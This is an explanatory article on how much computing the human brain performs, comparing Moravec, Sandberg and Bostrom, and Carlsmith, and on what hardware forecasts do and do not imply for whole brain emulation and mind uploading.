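# When Computers Will Match the Human Brain, and What That Means for Mind Uploading

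## What it means for a computer to match a brain

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology in which a computer model reproduces what goes on inside a brain closely enough to behave as the brain would. Mind uploading is whole brain emulation of a particular person, meant to preserve that person's mind. Nobody has yet emulated a mouse brain, let alone a human one.

Much of the plausibility of mind uploading comes from comparing brains with computers. Since the late 1980s, researchers have tried to express the brain's work as a computing speed and predict when machines will reach it. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought a full human emulation possible before mid-century if a model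 of the brain's electrical behavior turns out to be detailed enough. Some futurists argue from such dates that people alive today could escape death by becoming software.

The phrase "matching the human brain" is used for two kinds of forecast. Moravec, a roboticist, asked about computers that could do what people do, while Sandberg and Bostrom asked about computers that could run a copy of a brain. Telling the two apart takes a little knowledge of neuroscience and computing.

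### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell that specializes in sending and receiving signals. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that a human brain has about 86 billion of them. About 69 billion are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the head with a tenth of the brain's volume, and about 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. A neuron has a cell body, dendrites (branches that receive signals) and an axon (a long fiber that carries signals away). The tip of an axon meets another neuron at a synapse, a junction with a thin gap.

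Synapses are much harder to count than neurons. Estimates for the whole brain range from 10^14 to 10^15, and that tenfold uncertainty carries over to any computing estimate that multiplies by the number of synapses. The most precise figure, 164 trillion give or take 17 percent, covers only the neocortex, which is most of the cortex.

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) gives the standard account of how a signal travels. A neuron keeps a voltage across its outer membrane. If the voltage passes a threshold, proteins in the membrane (ion channels) open and let charged atoms in, and a brief electrical pulse, the spike, runs down the axon. At a synapse, the spike may release a chemical that crosses the gap and pushes the next neuron's voltage up or down. Modelers summarize the size of the push in one number, the synaptic weight. Weights change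 with activity, which is part of how a brain learns.

Most neurons fire rarely. Recordings from human patients often show resting averages of 0.5 to 4 spikes per second, and some cortical neurons reach 10 to 20 or more during a task. Carlsmith prefers an average of 0.1 to 1, because the brain's limited energy supply restricts how often neurons can spike and because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells.

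This simple picture leaves out that neurons also release substances that diffuse through the tissue and affect whole groups of cells. Some neurons pass current directly to each other, without a chemical step. Glia, the non-neuronal cells that are about as numerous as neurons, may do more than maintenance. A model can include or omit any of these, and the finest features it represents set its level of detail. Much of the disagreement about the brain's computing is about which level is enough.

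### Measuring a computer

The usual measure of computing speed is FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. One operation adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two numbers that the computer stores in a form like scientific notation. A petaflop is 10^15 operations per second and an exaflop is 10^18. Older forecasts often use MIPS, millions of instructions per second. In his 1998 book, Moravec estimated that matching overall human behavior would take about 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second. Instructions and floating-point operations are different units, so comparisons between MIPS and FLOP/s figures are rough.

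The brain does not do floating-point arithmetic. Carlsmith assumes only that a computer with enough FLOP/s could perform the same tasks, however the brain does them.

A FLOP/s figure needs its precision stated, meaning the number of bits in each number. *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Lux, a machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that entered the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers in November 2026, can reach 317 petaflops with 64-bit numbers and peaks at 20 exaflops with 8-bit numbers, about 63 times as many. The TOP500 ranks machines at 64 bits, but Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be enough for the effect of one spike at one synapse. A machine could therefore run a simple brain model much faster than its TOP500 rank suggests.

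A brain model also needs enough memory. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simplified model of a mouse brain would need around 0.1 petaflops and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. A single modern AI chip is fast enough for that, but the most memory on any chip they cite is 288 gigabytes. Forecasts based on FLOP/s alone ignore this problem. Carlsmith explicitly sets it aside by assuming that there is as much memory and communication as the arithmetic needs.

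### Simulation and emulation

A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation reproduces their internal causes at some chosen level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom took the word "emulation" from computer science, where an emulator lets one computer run another's programs by imitating how the other's processor and memory handle information. The emulator ignores the voltages in the other computer's circuits because only the stored bits matter to the programs.

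They also give the distinction in symbols. Suppose a system has a state x that changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) for an input I, and its output is g(x(t)). A second system, with its own state X, rule F and output function G, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, when both start in matching states and receive the same inputs. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f after translating the states of one system into those of the other.

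Applied strictly, this standard would rule out emulating brains. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny initial difference between copy and original can grow until they behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom use a looser standard, which lets an emulation diverge from the original as long as it does only what the original could have done under the same kind of noise.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary holds too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote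 it, so many different brain states would fit the same text. Better imitation does not supply the missing information, which is why chatbots built from someone's letters and messages are a separate subject from uploading.

To emulate a brain, according to Sandberg and Bostrom, builders need a database of its parts and connections and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. They do not need to understand the brain as a whole. If the parts and rules are right, thinking should result even if no one can explain how. This makes emulation attractive to people who doubt that programmers could write a mind from scratch. Emulation also depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, the assumption that there is a level between atoms and whole brain regions at which simpler rules can replace the finer details. If no such level exists, they write, whole brain emulation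 is infeasible.

### Three meanings of "match"

In the weakest sense, a computer matches a brain if it can perform the same cognitive tasks. Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s would be enough for any cognitive task a human brain can perform. He defines a task as a relation between inputs and outputs, such as reading a description of a software problem and writing working code within an hour. The resulting figure is a capability estimate, because the definition leaves out how the computer does the task, consciousness, and personal identity.

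Capability estimates give an amount of computing power that would be enough to match the brain's abilities, which may be more than the minimum needed. Carlsmith compares this to planning a brick bridge by studying a steel one. Studying the steel bridge might establish that 100,000 bricks are enough, but not the smallest number that would do, and it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge "equals". Hardware alone is also not enough, because a computer as powerful as the brain can't perform any tasks without a trained program. Training can take far more computation than running the program afterward. An image classifier that Carlsmith mentions uses about 10^10 operations to label a picture, but its training took about 10^19.

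A stronger meaning is that a computer could emulate a human brain, though not any particular person's. Sandberg and Bostrom call this a species-generic emulation, and require it to show the full range of typical human behavior and learning. An emulation estimate gives the computing power this needs, which rises steeply as the emulation becomes more detailed.

Mind uploading also requires the emulation to be of a particular person. Under the test Sandberg and Bostrom propose, an individual emulation's activity should resemble the original brain's more than any other brain's, and the emulation should keep most of that person's memories and skills.

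Computers could match the brain's tasks, run a generic emulation, and emulate a particular person in different decades. Suppose 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for the brain's tasks, which Carlsmith thinks more likely than not. Suppose a generic emulation needs a spiking model, a network of simplified neurons that exchange discrete pulses, at 10^18 FLOP/s. Suppose also that what is particular to one person depends on ion channels and voltages along each neuron's branches, as some experts thought at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that modeling these takes 10^22 FLOP/s. On the faster of their two hardware trends, a million dollars buys these three speeds in 2008, 2019 and 2033. On the slower one, the years are 2023, 2042 and 2068. Uploading a person would need the third speed, so the first year on each trend is not a date for uploading.

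The extra computing resources in this example are needed entirely because of the finer level of detail. At the same level, a model of a particular person has as many neurons and synapses as a generic brain model, and Sandberg and Bostrom see no difference in storage between a network with scanned connections and one with random connections of the same structure. The individual model also needs the right values for all those connections, which faster computers do not provide.

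### Which computer

The date also depends on which machine the forecaster has in mind. One candidate is the world's largest supercomputer. China's LineShine ranked first on the TOP500 list in June 2026, at 2.198 exaflops with 64-bit numbers, and again in November, according to *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). But the list no longer includes the largest concentrations of computing power. *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (ITPro, 2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI in which the two largest AI data centers together have the equivalent of more than 2.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. Lux, the Oak Ridge machine, has a little over 4,000 chips.

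Other forecasts concern a system that costs $1 million, roughly what a laboratory or a company might buy, and others a $1,000 home computer. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a project with a billion dollars reaches a given speed 11 to 19 years before one with a million, depending on the trend. By the same arithmetic, the $1,000 computer reaches it another 11 to 19 years later. For the 10^22 FLOP/s model on the faster trend, the dates are about 2022 for the billion-dollar project, 2033 for the $1 million system and 2044 for the $1,000 computer. Forecasts that give these three different years could therefore differ only in the budget they assume.

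Price-performance, the speed that a dollar buys, varies between kinds of machine as well as over time, but dividing budgets like this assumes that it is the same in every class. Carlsmith notes that in 2020 a single chip offered about 10^14 FLOP/s for about $10,000, while the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku offered about 4×10^17 FLOP/s for about $1 billion. The chip gave 25 times as much speed per dollar, partly because Fugaku's price also covered six years of development.

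Which class matters depends on the purpose. A first emulation could run on the largest computer available, and it could run slowly, since a machine with enough memory but too little speed can still run the model at a fraction of the brain's pace. Before uploading is an option for ordinary people, the price of running one mind has to fall to what a person can pay for as long as the upload is meant to last.

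### From a computing estimate to a person's survival

The argument that a person alive today could live on as an upload runs through six steps:

1. Researchers estimate the FLOP/s that a brain, or a model of one, requires.
2. Forecasters extend the past trend in computing speed or price-performance.
3. The trend reaches the estimate in some year, for some class of machine. This is hardware parity.
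4. By then, or soon after, scanning can record a particular brain at the level of detail that the model needs.
5. Software turns the scan into a model that runs and behaves as that person would.
6. The running model is that person, who has therefore survived.

The predicted year comes from step 3 and is an estimate for a computer. It applies to uploading a person only if steps 4 and 5 keep to the same schedule and step 6 is true. Advocates can cite decades of measurements showing growth in computing speed, but they have no comparable record for complete human brain scans, because nobody has made one at the level of single synapses. Better hardware also would not help determine whether a copy is the same person as the original.

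The reports that supply the numbers do not examine whether an emulation would be the same person as the original. Sandberg and Bostrom list the emulation of an individual brain, the emulation of a conscious mind, and "personal identity emulation" as separate success criteria, and they decline to examine the last two. They do mention "digital immortality", but only if emulating particular brains proves possible and affordable, and if someone can answer the worries about individual identity. Zanichelli and colleagues also leave out consciousness and the preservation of personality. Sandberg and Bostrom's table only defines step 6, as an emulation that continues the original mind, so that someone about to be scanned could rationally care about its future as their own.

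## Estimating how much computing the human brain does

Published estimates of the brain's computing range from about 10^12 to about 10^21 operations per second, a billionfold spread. The figure can't be looked up like a chip's, because nobody knows which of the brain's many physical processes matter to its work. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, describes four methods of estimating it: counting the signals that neurons send, scaling up from a part of the brain that machines can imitate, reasoning from the brain's energy use, and comparing how fast brains and computers move information. He consulted more than 30 experts, and he cautions in the full report that the people he interviewed may have leaned toward low figures.

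### Counting signals at synapses

Most estimates multiply three numbers: how many synapses the brain has, how often a spike arrives at each one, and how many operations a computer needs to reproduce the effect of one arrival. Carlsmith uses a low and a high value for each.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Spikes arriving at synapses per second, whole brain | 10^13 | 10^15 |
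| Operations per arriving spike | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10^13 | 10^17 |

The estimates differ by a factor of 10,000. The synapse count and the firing rate each account for a factor of 10, and the operations per spike account for a factor of 100.

Earlier authors used the same method with much higher firing rates. In 1989, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle multiplied 10^15 synapses by 10 spikes per second and got 10^16. In 1999, the futurist Ray Kurzweil multiplied 10^14 connections by 200 calculations per second and got 2×10^16. A similar calculation in his 2005 book gave about 10^16, the figure most often associated with him. At one spike per second, Kurzweil's 10^14 connections would give only 10^14.

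The energy argument against such high rates comes from the neuroscientist Peter Lennie, who calculated in 2003 that the cortex has enough energy for an average of about 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, or 0.94 if every assumption is chosen to make the energy used per spike low. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and 13 would use more than the whole body. Carlsmith therefore thinks an average of 10 spikes per second is possible but unlikely, and strongly doubts 100.

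The low value of one operation per spike assumes that a computer only has to add the synaptic weight to a running total. But the ion channels in real synapses open and close over some 20 milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimates 40 operations per spike for that process alone. Synapses are also unreliable, often releasing no chemical when a spike arrives. Carlsmith doubts that copying this randomness would take much computing, since most network models leave it out and a computer can generate random numbers with few operations. His high value of 100 operations per spike more than covers Sarpeshkar's figure.

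Both values also assume that a synapse needs no computation while no spike is arriving. A program that updated every synapse once per millisecond, as some brain simulations do, would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s at one operation per update. Counting time steps instead of spikes therefore changes the estimate more than the uncertainty about the number of synapses does.

The full calculation has to cover three more things. The first is whether each neuron fires. The brain has far fewer neurons than synapses, but a program may have to check each neuron a thousand times a second. Carlsmith finds that simple neuron models would also need between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

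Learning is harder to estimate, because neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain does it. Some candidate rules need little computing. A Hebbian rule, which strengthens or weakens a synapse according to the activity on both sides of it, may take three to five operations per update. Gradient descent, the standard method for training artificial networks, roughly doubles the computing needed to run the network. Carlsmith also points to Lennie's energy figures, in which ordinary signaling uses more than half of the neocortex's energy, leaving less than half for learning and everything else. He allows up to 100 operations per spike for learning, the same as for signaling, and lists learning among his largest uncertainties. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist he interviewed, suggested that the brain may adjust its ion channels as well as its synapses, and there are far more channels.

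Neurons and glia do more than send spikes across chemical synapses, and these other processes clearly affect behavior in some cases. Carlsmith guesses that they would not add much to an estimate that already reaches 10^17 FLOP/s, because most of them are slower, rarer or less precise than spikes. For example, a nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release one packet of a neuropeptide, a signaling chemical that diffuses through the tissue. By one estimate, glia and other non-neuronal cells each use about 3 percent as much energy as a neuron, so if glia did most of the brain's information processing, they would do it with a small share of the brain's energy. Electrical synapses are harder to dismiss, since they are fast and a model may have to update them at every time step. Here Carlsmith mostly defers to the field, which treats them as minor.

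The total could also be far too high. Suppose an engineer who did not understand computers tried the same method on the V100, an Nvidia graphics chip. It has about 2×10^10 transistors and ticks about 10^9 times a second, so one operation per transistor per tick gives 2×10^19 FLOP/s. The chip delivers about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. The method works only if it counts the right parts, and neurons may be too fine a unit, because thousands of neighboring neurons often act together in patterns that about ten variables can describe. The brain may need many cells to represent one quantity reliably, while a computer could store it as a single number.

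### Scaling up from a part that machines can imitate

In the second method, the forecaster finds a part of the brain whose job a computer can do, measures how much computing the job takes, and multiplies that by the ratio of the whole brain's size to the part's size. This method doesn't require analyzing neurons.

Moravec based his estimate on the retina, the thin sheet of neural tissue at the back of the eye. It processes what the eye sees and sends the result to the brain along the optic nerve, a bundle of about a million fibers. He treated the retina's work as detecting edges and motion. His experience with robot vision suggested that each detection takes about 100 calculations. Each fiber covers one patch of the visual field, and he allowed ten detections per patch per second because people cannot tell individual images apart much faster than that. A million fibers times 100 calculations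 times ten detections per second gives 10^9 calculations per second for the retina. Moravec then scaled this up by weight. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as a 0.02-gram retina, and he rounded this ratio up to 100,000 to get 10^14 calculations per second for the brain.

The weakest step is scaling from the retina to the whole brain. Sarpeshkar gives the retina's weight as 0.4 grams, twenty times Moravec's figure, and using that weight reduces the brain's total to about 4×10^12. Scaling by the number of neurons gives 10^12 to 10^13, and by synapses 10^14 to 10^15. Moravec defended scaling by weight and volume, arguing that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, objected that the retina and the rest of the brain have different structures, and preferred to count neurons.

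Moravec's description of the retina's job is also incomplete. Neuroscientists have found that the retina anticipates the path of moving objects, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, and adjusts to changes in light. Newer models try to capture more of this by predicting the spikes in the optic nerve. Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained an artificial neural network on salamander retinas in 2019, and Batty and colleagues trained one on primate retinas in 2017. Carlsmith roughly estimates that modeling a whole human retina this way would take 10^13 or 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling up the estimates from the two networks to the whole brain gives a range of 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

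Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence for a higher figure because he is unsure how the networks would scale to a million fibers and suspects that they use more arithmetic than the job requires. The salamander network uses about 2×10^10 FLOP/s to predict how 2,500 cells respond to a 50-by-50-pixel gray image. An image classifier uses about half that to process ten much larger color images a second, and it presumably has to find edges along the way.

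Another version of the method starts with that classifier, EfficientNet-B2, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as a person, using 10^9 operations per picture. People can recognize about ten pictures a second, so matching their pace takes 10^10 FLOP/s. The forecaster then has to guess what share of the brain does the same job, and how much more computing the classifier would need to be truly as good as a person. Carlsmith assumes that the visual cortex, which handles sight, contains 1 to 10 percent of the brain's neurons, and that its first area, V1, contains 0.3 to 3 percent.

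| | Share of the brain doing the classifier's job | Extra computing for human quality | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1–1% (a tenth of the visual cortex) | 10 times | 10^13–10^14 |
| Middle | 0.01–0.1% (a hundredth of the visual cortex) | 100 times | 10^15–10^16 |
| High | 0.003–0.03% (a hundredth of V1) | 1,000 times | 3×10^16–3×10^17 |

In the middle row, for example, a human-quality classifier takes 10^12 FLOP/s, and dividing by 0.1 percent gives 10^15. Carlsmith calls the inputs "very made-up". The visual cortex does much more than name objects, and even V1 responds to an animal's own movements. When Cadena and colleagues recorded from 307 neurons in monkey V1, the picture on the screen explained more than 15 percent of the variation in activity for only about half of them. The share that the method needs may not have a true value. Carlsmith compares estimating it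 to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates, where even "at least a millionth" is not obviously a sensible answer.

Still, the comparison is some evidence against the highest estimates. To get a whole-brain figure far above 10^17, one has to assume that the classifier does less than about a thousandth of what a hundredth of V1 does. A different program would change that fraction. EfficientDet-D7, which locates objects in a picture as well as naming them, uses 300 times as many operations, and there is no obvious reason to prefer either program as a stand-in for sight.

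### Limits from energy

The third method looks for a ceiling. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information has a minimum energy cost, and most physicists now accept the principle. Erasing one bit releases at least

E = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38×10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. The brain is at about 310 kelvin, so the minimum is about 3×10^-21 joules. The brain uses at most about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, and dividing one by the other shows that it can erase at most 7×10^21 bits per second.

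Ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits. Adding two 8-bit numbers produces one 8-bit number, so unless the machine keeps an input, it erases at least 8 bits. A perfect computer running on 20 watts could therefore do at most about 10^21 such operations per second. Real multiplication circuits also discard intermediate results. The most efficient design that Carlsmith cites erases 512 bits per 8-bit multiplication, which lowers the maximum to about 10^19 per second.

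This is a ceiling for a computer that runs on the brain's power. It is also a ceiling on the computing needed to match the brain only if the brain's own computation erases information as this arithmetic does, which it may not. For example, a machine that multiplies two nonzero numbers and keeps one of them beside the product can recover the other, so it has erased nothing. In theory, any computation can run this way with a modest increase in time and memory. A brain that did so could, without breaking any physical law, do work that would take a conventional computer more than 10^21 FLOP/s to reproduce.

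Several of the physicists Carlsmith interviewed doubted that the brain computes almost without erasing information. Jess Riedel pointed out that perception consists largely of discarding information. The brain has to reduce the trillions of photons that reach the eye to something like a choice between dodging a flying rock to the left or to the right. Carlsmith finds the evidence from the brain's hardware more persuasive. A single spike in the cortex releases 10^10 to 10^11 times the energy k × T, roughly the minimum needed to erase one bit, and conveys little more than that the neuron fired. The V100 uses about 10^9 times the minimum for each operation. The brain's signals therefore show no sign of the extreme energy efficiency that nearly erasure-free computing would require. Carlsmith concludes that a requirement above 10^21 FLOP/s is unlikely, though he does not treat the argument as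 proof.

Merkle used energy to estimate how much computing the brain does, rather than to set an upper limit on it. He worked out how much energy a spike loses as it travels a given distance and how many synapses it meets along the way. From these he calculated that the brain's power could support about 2×10^15 synaptic events per second, a fifth of what he got by counting synapses and guessing a firing rate. This method doesn't require knowing how often neurons fire, but it does depend on how much of the brain's power goes into sending spikes. Harris and Attwell later estimated that share at only 17 percent in the brain's gray matter.

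### Comparing how fast information moves

Computers spend much of their time moving data, and engineers test how well a supercomputer does this by having it follow links through a large random network. The score, in traversed edges per second (TEPS), is the number of links it follows each second. AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI, counted each spike crossing a synapse as one traversed edge and estimated that the brain runs at 2×10^13 to 6×10^14 TEPS. Eight leading supercomputers had a fairly steady ratio of 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS. If the brain has the same ratio, it performs 10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s.

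This estimate mostly repeats the synapse-count method, so it adds little independent evidence. AI Impacts puts the number of synapses at 1.8 to 3.2×10^14 and the average firing rate at 0.1 to 2 per second, and multiplying those gives exactly its range for TEPS. The main difference is that it uses 500 to 600 operations per arriving spike, where Carlsmith uses 1 to 100. The larger number comes from the design of eight supercomputers, and there is no particular reason to expect the brain to have the same balance between arithmetic and communication.

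Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Carlsmith's project, compared communication in the brain with that in a V100 GPU and found the brain about equal or slightly worse. That would suggest the brain performs 10^14 FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith reports both estimates without vetting them and gives the method little weight.

### Dendrites and the case for 10^21

Most of these figures are based on a model in which a neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total is high enough. Dendrites, the branches that receive the inputs, may do more than add. They contain ion channels and can produce local spikes, so two signals that arrive together on one branch can have a different effect from the same two signals on separate branches. In 2017, Moore and colleagues recorded from live animals and found that dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as the cell bodies they feed.

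In 2015 the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers argued in a blog post that older estimates had missed almost all of the brain's computing because they ignored dendrites. He compared each neuron to a convolutional network, a type of image-recognition program that slides small grids of weights across its input. For a granule cell, a tiny and very common neuron in the cerebellum, he used a grid of 60 weights, based on four dendrites with three branches each over five time steps. For a Purkinje cell, a much rarer neuron with about 100,000 synapses, he used a grid of 10 by 1,000 by 5. His total for the brain was 1.075×10^21 FLOP/s, an average of about 10^10 per neuron. He regards this as a lower bound because it leaves out learning, glia, and the work of proteins and genes inside the cell.

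Dettmers's estimate has serious problems. He describes most neurons as firing 50 to 1,000 times a second, far more often than Lennie's energy figures allow. He also attributes almost all of the brain's computing to the cerebellum, which uses less than a tenth of the brain's energy. His figure of 10^21 is about the most that a physically perfect computer could do with 8-bit numbers on the brain's entire power supply. He could still be right, because his figure is the computing needed to imitate neurons, and the neurons may get their results some other way. But his estimate requires the brain to be extraordinarily efficient in a part that receives little energy.

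A later experiment supports high estimates more directly. In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, the output of a detailed computer model of one neuron from the cortex. Only a large network with seven layers succeeded. When they removed the effect of NMDA receptors from the model, a small network with one hidden layer was enough, which suggests that these receptors account for much of the complexity. Carlsmith calculates that the large network uses about 2×10^10 FLOP/s. For 10^11 neurons, that makes 2×10^21 FLOP/s, close to the total Dettmers reached by a very different method.

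Carlsmith does not put much weight on it. The network reproduces a model of a neuron, not a living one, and it may match the timing of individual spikes more exactly than the brain needs. Beniaguev and colleagues say a smaller network might do as well. It also doesn't follow that a neuron can do whatever the network can, just as a hurricane can't do the work of the supercomputer needed to predict it. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a more informative test, in which a single living neuron would be taught to recognize handwritten digits, as a network of that size can. Christiano was very skeptical that this would work.

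One argument for low estimates is based on the shape of dendrites. Dario Amodei, who advised Carlsmith's project, suggested that much of what dendrites do is add up groups of inputs and apply a simple nonlinear rule to each sum. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, adding them takes 1,000 operations and applying a rule at the cell body takes perhaps 10 more, for a total of 1,010. If the inputs are divided among ten branches, and each branch adds its own 100 inputs and applies its own rule before passing the result to the cell body, the total rises to 1,120, only about a tenth more. A tree can't have more branching points than inputs, so even the most elaborate dendrites would multiply the number of operations by about 11.

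The argument works if a computer updates every input at every time step, but the low totals in the synapse count come from skipping synapses that receive no spike. With 1,000 inputs each firing once per second on average, about one spike arrives each millisecond. The simple neuron then needs 11 operations per millisecond, while a neuron with 100 branches, each applying its rule every millisecond, needs about 1,100. Dendrites would therefore multiply the computing required by a hundred, unless the program can also skip inactive branches. Carlsmith calls dendrites probably the largest uncertainty in how much computing firing decisions take, and on balance he sides with the experts who expect a modest increase.

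### What counts as an operation

The estimates disagree partly because they use different units. Merkle counted synaptic events, Moravec counted the calculations of a robot-vision program, and Dettmers counted the multiplications and additions in a convolutional network. Even if all three were converted to FLOP/s, they would measure different things. Moravec estimated the computing needed to do the retina's job, while the retina networks of 2017 and 2019 reproduce the signals that real cells send. The figures from those networks are at least 10,000 times higher than Moravec's, partly because the retina does more than he supposed and partly because copying a cell's output can take more computing than getting the same useful result in another way.

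For tasks that brains do badly, the number of spikes a brain uses can be enormously larger than the number of operations the task requires. A person who multiplies two 32-bit numbers mentally uses a great many spikes, while a computer needs one operation. The spike count therefore overstates the computing that the task requires, but we can learn almost nothing about the person's brain from the operation count.

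This is why Carlsmith states his conclusion as an amount of computing that would be enough. He judges that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not sufficient for the brain's tasks, and he puts the chance that they require more than 10^21 FLOP/s below 10 percent. He gives the most weight to synapse counting. He takes the visual cortex comparison as a sign that the range of 10^13 to 10^17 isn't far too low, and the retina networks as a weaker sign that it might be. He finds the reasons for going below this range more convincing than the reasons for going above it. Evolution had to build the brain from slow, unreliable cells that fit inside a skull and grow from a small genome, and engineers don't face these constraints. His probabilities are subjective, and he stresses that neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

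### What recent AI systems add

In 2020 the AI systems available for comparison with the brain were image classifiers, speech recognizers and game-playing programs. Carlsmith's examples of tasks for a brain-matching computer were much harder. They included writing code for a complex problem within an hour, reviewing within a week a paper submitted to the journal *Nature*, and earning a perfect score in six hours on new problems from the Putnam, an American university mathematics contest. By late 2026 AI systems often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. These systems run on data-center chips, so it is possible to estimate how much arithmetic they use.

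The companies with the strongest systems do not publish the details, but we can roughly estimate how much computing a language model uses. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. For each token, it does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, much as experience adjusts synaptic weights. A model that has 10^12 parameters and writes 50 tokens per second therefore runs at about 10^14 FLOP/s, a tenth of Carlsmith's best guess for the brain. Many models need less computing than this because they use only some of their parameters for each token, though many jobs run several copies of a model at once and so need more.

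Because people and models work at different speeds, it is better to compare the total arithmetic each does for a whole job. A brain that ran at 10^15 FLOP/s would do about 3×10^19 operations in an eight-hour day. The model in the example would do as many after reading and writing about 14 million tokens. If it finishes a day's programming in fewer tokens, it has used less computing than the programmer's brain would by Carlsmith's estimate. At 10^21 FLOP/s, the brain would do 3×10^25 operations in a day, equivalent to more than ten trillion tokens, so a model that used a few hundred million tokens would still have done far less computing.

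In one respect this is better evidence than the vision comparison. The system completes a whole task that would otherwise occupy a whole person, so nobody has to guess what fraction of the visual cortex a classifier replaces. It also undermines Dettmers's argument, based on his estimate of 10^21, that a technological singularity was unlikely this century. He thought it naive to expect general intelligence from much less computing than the brain has. He added that nobody could disprove the claim that engineers could find better algorithms than the brain's, and that the only way to prove it was to do it. For programming and a good deal of mathematics, engineers have now come close to doing it. This doesn't change his estimate for the brain itself, because finding a way to do a task with less computing doesn't show how much computing the brain uses to do it.

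The evidence covers only some of what brains do. Evolution had little reason to make the brain efficient at programming or proving theorems, so these tasks may be closer to mental multiplication than to sight. For the same reason, Carlsmith considers recognizing objects such as predators and food a better test of the brain's capacity than board games. AI systems still make mistakes about pictures that people find easy, and no robot has a person's general dexterity. Carlsmith also requires the computer to learn new skills, which people often do from a few examples. The Go program AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in training, and today's language models also need far more practice than a person gets. Estimates of the computing needed to run a trained model leave out the computing used to train it.

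The dispute over dendrites matters more for uploading than the success of AI does, because a copy of a brain may have to reproduce what dendrites do, no matter how little computing other machines need for the same work.

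## How much more computing a copy of a brain would need

An estimate of the computing needed to match the brain's capabilities assumes that engineers can do the brain's work in any way they can find. Engineers building an emulation lose most of that freedom, because the model has to pass through the same internal states as the brain at the chosen level of detail. If a neuron's firing depends on how signals combine in its dendrites, the model has to include dendrites, even if a shorter program would give equally useful results.

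The builder can still save computing by simplifying the processes below the chosen level. Sandberg and Bostrom explain this with emulators of old computers. If only the result of a calculation matters, the emulator can let the new processor do the sum in its own way. If the old machine produced an analog video effect, the emulator may have to model its electronics in detail. Likewise, a brain emulation can replace ion channels with a simple rule if only their overall effect on the neuron's firing matters.

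Copying a particular person leaves even less room to replace brain regions with more efficient programs. If memories depend on the strengths of particular synapses, an unrelated program that replaced a region would have nowhere to store the strengths measured in the scan. The machine might have the region's abilities but none of that person's memories.

### The 2008 levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap has eleven levels of detail, adapted from a list that John Fiala presented at the 2007 workshop. They give no computing figures for the two most abstract levels, which describe the brain as information-processing modules or as connected regions, or for the quantum level at the bottom. The table below shows the other eight, and each level includes the detail in the rows above it.

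| Level | What it adds | FLOP/s | Memory, terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network population model | Average activity of groups of neurons, and their connections | 10^15 | 50 |
| Spiking network | When each neuron fires, and the changing state of each synapse | 10^18 | 8,000 |
| Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages along each neuron's branches | 10^22 | 10,000 |
| Metabolites | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10^25 | 10^6 |
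| Proteins | Concentrations of proteins, and the activity of genes | 10^26 | 10^7 |
| Protein complexes | How proteins join into larger assemblies | 10^27 | 10^8 |
| Location of complexes | Where the assemblies are, and the cell's internal geometry | 10^30 | 10^9 |
| Single molecules | The position and velocity of each molecule | 10^43 | 3×10^14 |

Each speed is the number of things the model tracks, times the operations each one takes per time step, times the number of steps in a second. The population model has 10^13 connections, one operation each, and 100 steps per second, for a total of 10^15 operations per second. The molecular model has 10^25 molecules, 1,000 operations each, and 10^15 steps per second, for a total of 10^43. An ideal computer that spent only Landauer's minimum energy on 8-bit additions would need about 2×10^23 watts to run at that speed, some ten billion times the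 power humanity uses.

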